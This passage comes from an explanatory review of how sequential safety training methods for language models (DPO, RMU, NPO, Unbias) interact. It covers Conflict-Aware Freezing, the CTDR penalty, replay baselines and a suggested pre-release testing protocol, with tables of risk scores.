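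A more direct test would apply the same penalty to the same anchors along a random direction. If that preserved refusals equally well, it would suggest that the safety direction contributed little to preserving them. Meng and colleagues did not run this control.

### Freezing the neurons that two risks share

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) studied how a single method affects risks it isn't meant to change. After training with NPO, for example, Llama-3.2-1B failed to refuse 50% of requests for illegal acts, up from 37%. To prevent such side effects, they developed Conflict-Aware Freezing, which keeps certain neurons' weights at their original values while the method trains the rest of the model.

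They look for MLP neurons that matter to both risks, using the probability of a telltale token such as "Sure" as a stand-in for each risk. They then raise and lower each neuron's activation. If raising it reduces one risk and increases the other, they call the neuron conflict-entangled and freeze it. For neuron $k$ in layer $\ell$, the frozen weights are

$$\Theta_{\ell,k} = \big\{W_{\text{gate}}^{(\ell)}[k,:],\; W_{\text{up}}^{(\ell)}[k,:],\; W_{\text{down}}^{(\ell)}[:,k]\big\}.$$

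The first two sets of weights determine how strongly the neuron responds to its input, and the third determines what it adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.2-1B, the 52 neurons frozen for one case make up about 0.04% of all MLP neurons.

The table gives the five cases, and higher scores mean more risk. Privacy judgement measures how far the model's opinions on privacy-sensitive situations differ from people's. Bias recognition is the model's error rate at identifying stereotypes.

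| Model | Method | Affected risk | Neurons frozen | Original model | Ordinary training | With freezing | Increase offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Unbias | Privacy judgement | 52 | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NPO | Misuse | 83 | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unbias | Privacy judgement | 82 | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Unbias | Privacy judgement | 165 | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196.4% |
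| Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | Bias recognition | 82 | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100.0% |

A figure of 100% means freezing cancelled the whole unwanted increase. Anything higher means the model ended up with less of that risk than it had before any training. On Gemma-2-2B, Unbias raised the risk by 0.059, and the version with freezing scored 0.115 lower than the ordinary one. About half of that difference cancelled the increase, and the rest lowered the risk below its starting level. Preventing a side effect can't explain this further drop, so freezing must also have changed how Unbias affected the rest of the model.

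The percentages can be misleading when the original increase was small. The 100% for bias recognition amounts to less than one percentage point. The 63.4% for NPO is a much larger improvement, since the share of illegal requests the model failed to refuse fell by about eight points.

Each frozen version had to meet the same target for the method's main purpose as the ordinary version. Meng, Cong and colleagues report that all five did, but meeting a threshold is less informative than the gains reported for CTDR. The models with freezing also scored between 0.06 and 1.02 points higher on MMLU than those trained normally. This might mean that freezing made training gentler overall, which would reduce side effects whichever neurons were frozen.

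Freezing randomly chosen neurons as a control would test this. Meng, Cong and colleagues ran such a control only for a related experiment, in which they reset neurons' activations in the finished model to their original values. In the NPO misuse case, resetting the selected neurons reversed 94.8% of the rise in the probability of the telltale token, while resetting matched sets of other neurons reversed none of it, so the selected neurons do seem to matter in that case. For Unbias on Llama-3.1-8B, though, resetting the selected neurons reversed only 21.5% of the rise, while freezing them offset 78.5% of the increase in the full risk score. The two measures differ, but the wide gap suggests that freezing did more than keep those neurons' activations in place.

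### Applying the two remedies to DPO and RMU

Freezing fixes certain weights, but a frozen neuron can still behave differently because its input comes from layers that training has altered. CTDR lets any weight change and limits the activations themselves. It does this only on its anchors, so a prompt unlike any of them could still lose its protection.

The two methods also use different reference points. CTDR is meant to preserve what an earlier method achieved, so it compares the model with $M_1$, while Conflict-Aware Freezing keeps an untargeted risk near its level in the original model. To use freezing for DPO→RMU, a developer would have to fix the neurons at their values after DPO, which Meng, Cong and colleagues did not try. Freezing might also have little effect on RMU as Li and colleagues designed it, because that version already freezes all but three layers.

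RMU alone did not cause the problem that freezing is meant to solve. In the same study, it lowered the misuse score slightly on Llama-3.2-1B and did not change it significantly on Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B. This agrees with the control in ConflictEval, where RMU weakened safety on Llama-1B only when it followed DPO.

Hazardous knowledge could be harder for CTDR than TOFU. None of TOFU's invented authors appear in the harmful requests, so RMU's loss and the penalty apply to different prompts. If the forget set covers virology, some anchors will probably be about virology too. In the second section's example, RMU pulls such an activation's component along the refusal direction towards 0.14, while CTDR is meant to keep it at 4.0. An activation can't meet both targets at the same layer. On TOFU, 99.5% of RMU's gain survived, but less may survive on WMDP because of this conflict.

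### The missing comparison with replay

CTDR shows the model harmful requests throughout the second round of training, which ordinary RMU does not. A developer could do this more simply by replaying some of the DPO data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}},$$

with $\gamma$ controlling how much the old data counts. If the DPO loss keeps its original reference model, this also acts mainly when protection slips. If RMU cuts an example's margin from 4 to 1, the gradient factor $\sigma(-m)$ rises from 0.018 to 0.27 and the replayed example pulls much harder. Replay needs no risk direction, no supporting layers and no restoration test.

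Neither study tested how much exposure to harmful requests would help on its own. This is a serious gap for CTDR, because that exposure might account for much of the benefit. Conflict-Aware Freezing adds no training data, so exposure can't explain its results. Those results are some evidence that protecting a model's internals can help without replay, though they come from a different setting in which there was no earlier method to preserve.

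Replay compares well with other methods in ordinary fine-tuning. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes mixing in the original safety data as a widely used strategy. Developers often can't get that data, even for models with public weights, so Fang, Zhou and Chen had models generate a substitute, which greatly reduced the loss of safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compares several ways to preserve safety while a model learns a new task. Dark Experience Replay, which trains the model to reproduce stored outputs on old examples, gave the best balance of safety and usefulness.

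In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared two ways of using replay. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row (code, German summaries and science questions) and mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 training examples. One version learned the safe answers supplied with the safety examples, and another learned only to match the original model's output scores on them.

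On Mistral, learning the supplied answers lowered the attack success rate by 51.1 points compared with the original model, but it also raised wrongful refusals by 53.4 points on a test of harmless requests that look dangerous. Matching the original outputs lowered the attack success rate by only 5.4 points and raised wrongful refusals by 5.1. CTDR is closer to the matching version, since it preserves an earlier state and doesn't teach new answers. A fair comparison should therefore include both kinds of replay and count wrongful refusals. The attack success rate doesn't measure these refusals, so some of CTDR's negative RRRs could come from a model that refuses too much.

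Their results also weaken the case for focusing on protecting the refusal direction. The version that learned safe answers had the lower attack success rate, even though its refusal direction had rotated further from the original. On Llama, most of its refusals remained after the researchers removed the direction. Keeping the direction in place may be one way to keep a model safe, but it wasn't necessary for these models.

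For DPO→RMU, a useful experiment would give every version the same harmful requests. The first version would use CTDR, the second the same penalty along a random direction, and the third the DPO loss, while the fourth would match the outputs of the DPO-trained model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado included another control worth copying, in which the safety examples passed through the training procedure but contributed nothing to the loss. This control shows whether changing the batches and number of updates makes a difference by itself.

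### Testing a combination before release

Published results so far vary too much for a developer to rely on them for a pair of methods. They differ even for NPO applied alone, which made Llama-1B safer and Gemma-2B less safe in ConflictEval. Meng, Cong and colleagues found the opposite on both models, but they used different settings and a different measure of safety.

A developer should start by saving the original model and training four more, two with one method each and two with both methods in opposite orders. The first five rows below show both risks measured on these five models for Llama-1B. The last row adds CTDR, with scores calculated from its reported results.

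| Version of Llama-1B | Attack success rate | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.654 | 0.704 |
| DPO alone | 0.467 | 0.701 |
| RMU alone | 0.639 | 0.072 |
| DPO→RMU | 0.525 | 0.066 |
| RMU→DPO | 0.555 | 0.036 |
| DPO→RMU with CTDR | 0.457 | 0.068 |

The rows for each method alone show how much of DPO's protection was lost and how much of the change RMU causes by itself. Each order needs its own test because neither is reliably better. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that order also mattered in ordinary fine-tuning, where much of the variation in safety depended on which task came last.

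The developer should then repeat the training, not just the test, with different random seeds. Meng, Cong and colleagues evaluated each model five times, which shows how much its answers vary but not how much a second training run would differ. If a pair had no real tendency either way, all three of three runs would show a loss of protection about one time in eight, and all five of five runs about one time in 32. Five seeds would require 20 training runs without CTDR, half of them short RMU runs.

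The tests should include strong attacks as well as direct questions. After training with a safety method that unlearns harmful answers, Mistral-7B still refused every direct request for private information, but Meng, Cong and colleagues' success rate at extracting real email addresses from it rose from 34% to 54%. For RMU, the tests should also check whether the answers counted as safe are refusals or gibberish, and whether the model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

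Finally, the forget set should be the one the developer plans to use, not a stand-in such as TOFU. Meng, Cong and colleagues provide limited evidence from the public version of Zephyr-7B trained with RMU on hazardous texts. It refused 99.6% of direct requests for private information, the same as before RMU, and 94.7% of questions based on stereotypes, down from 95.8%. These subjects are far from virology and hacking, and the study gives no misuse score for the model because it counts safety as RMU's own target. A developer would still have to test requests for dangerous help.
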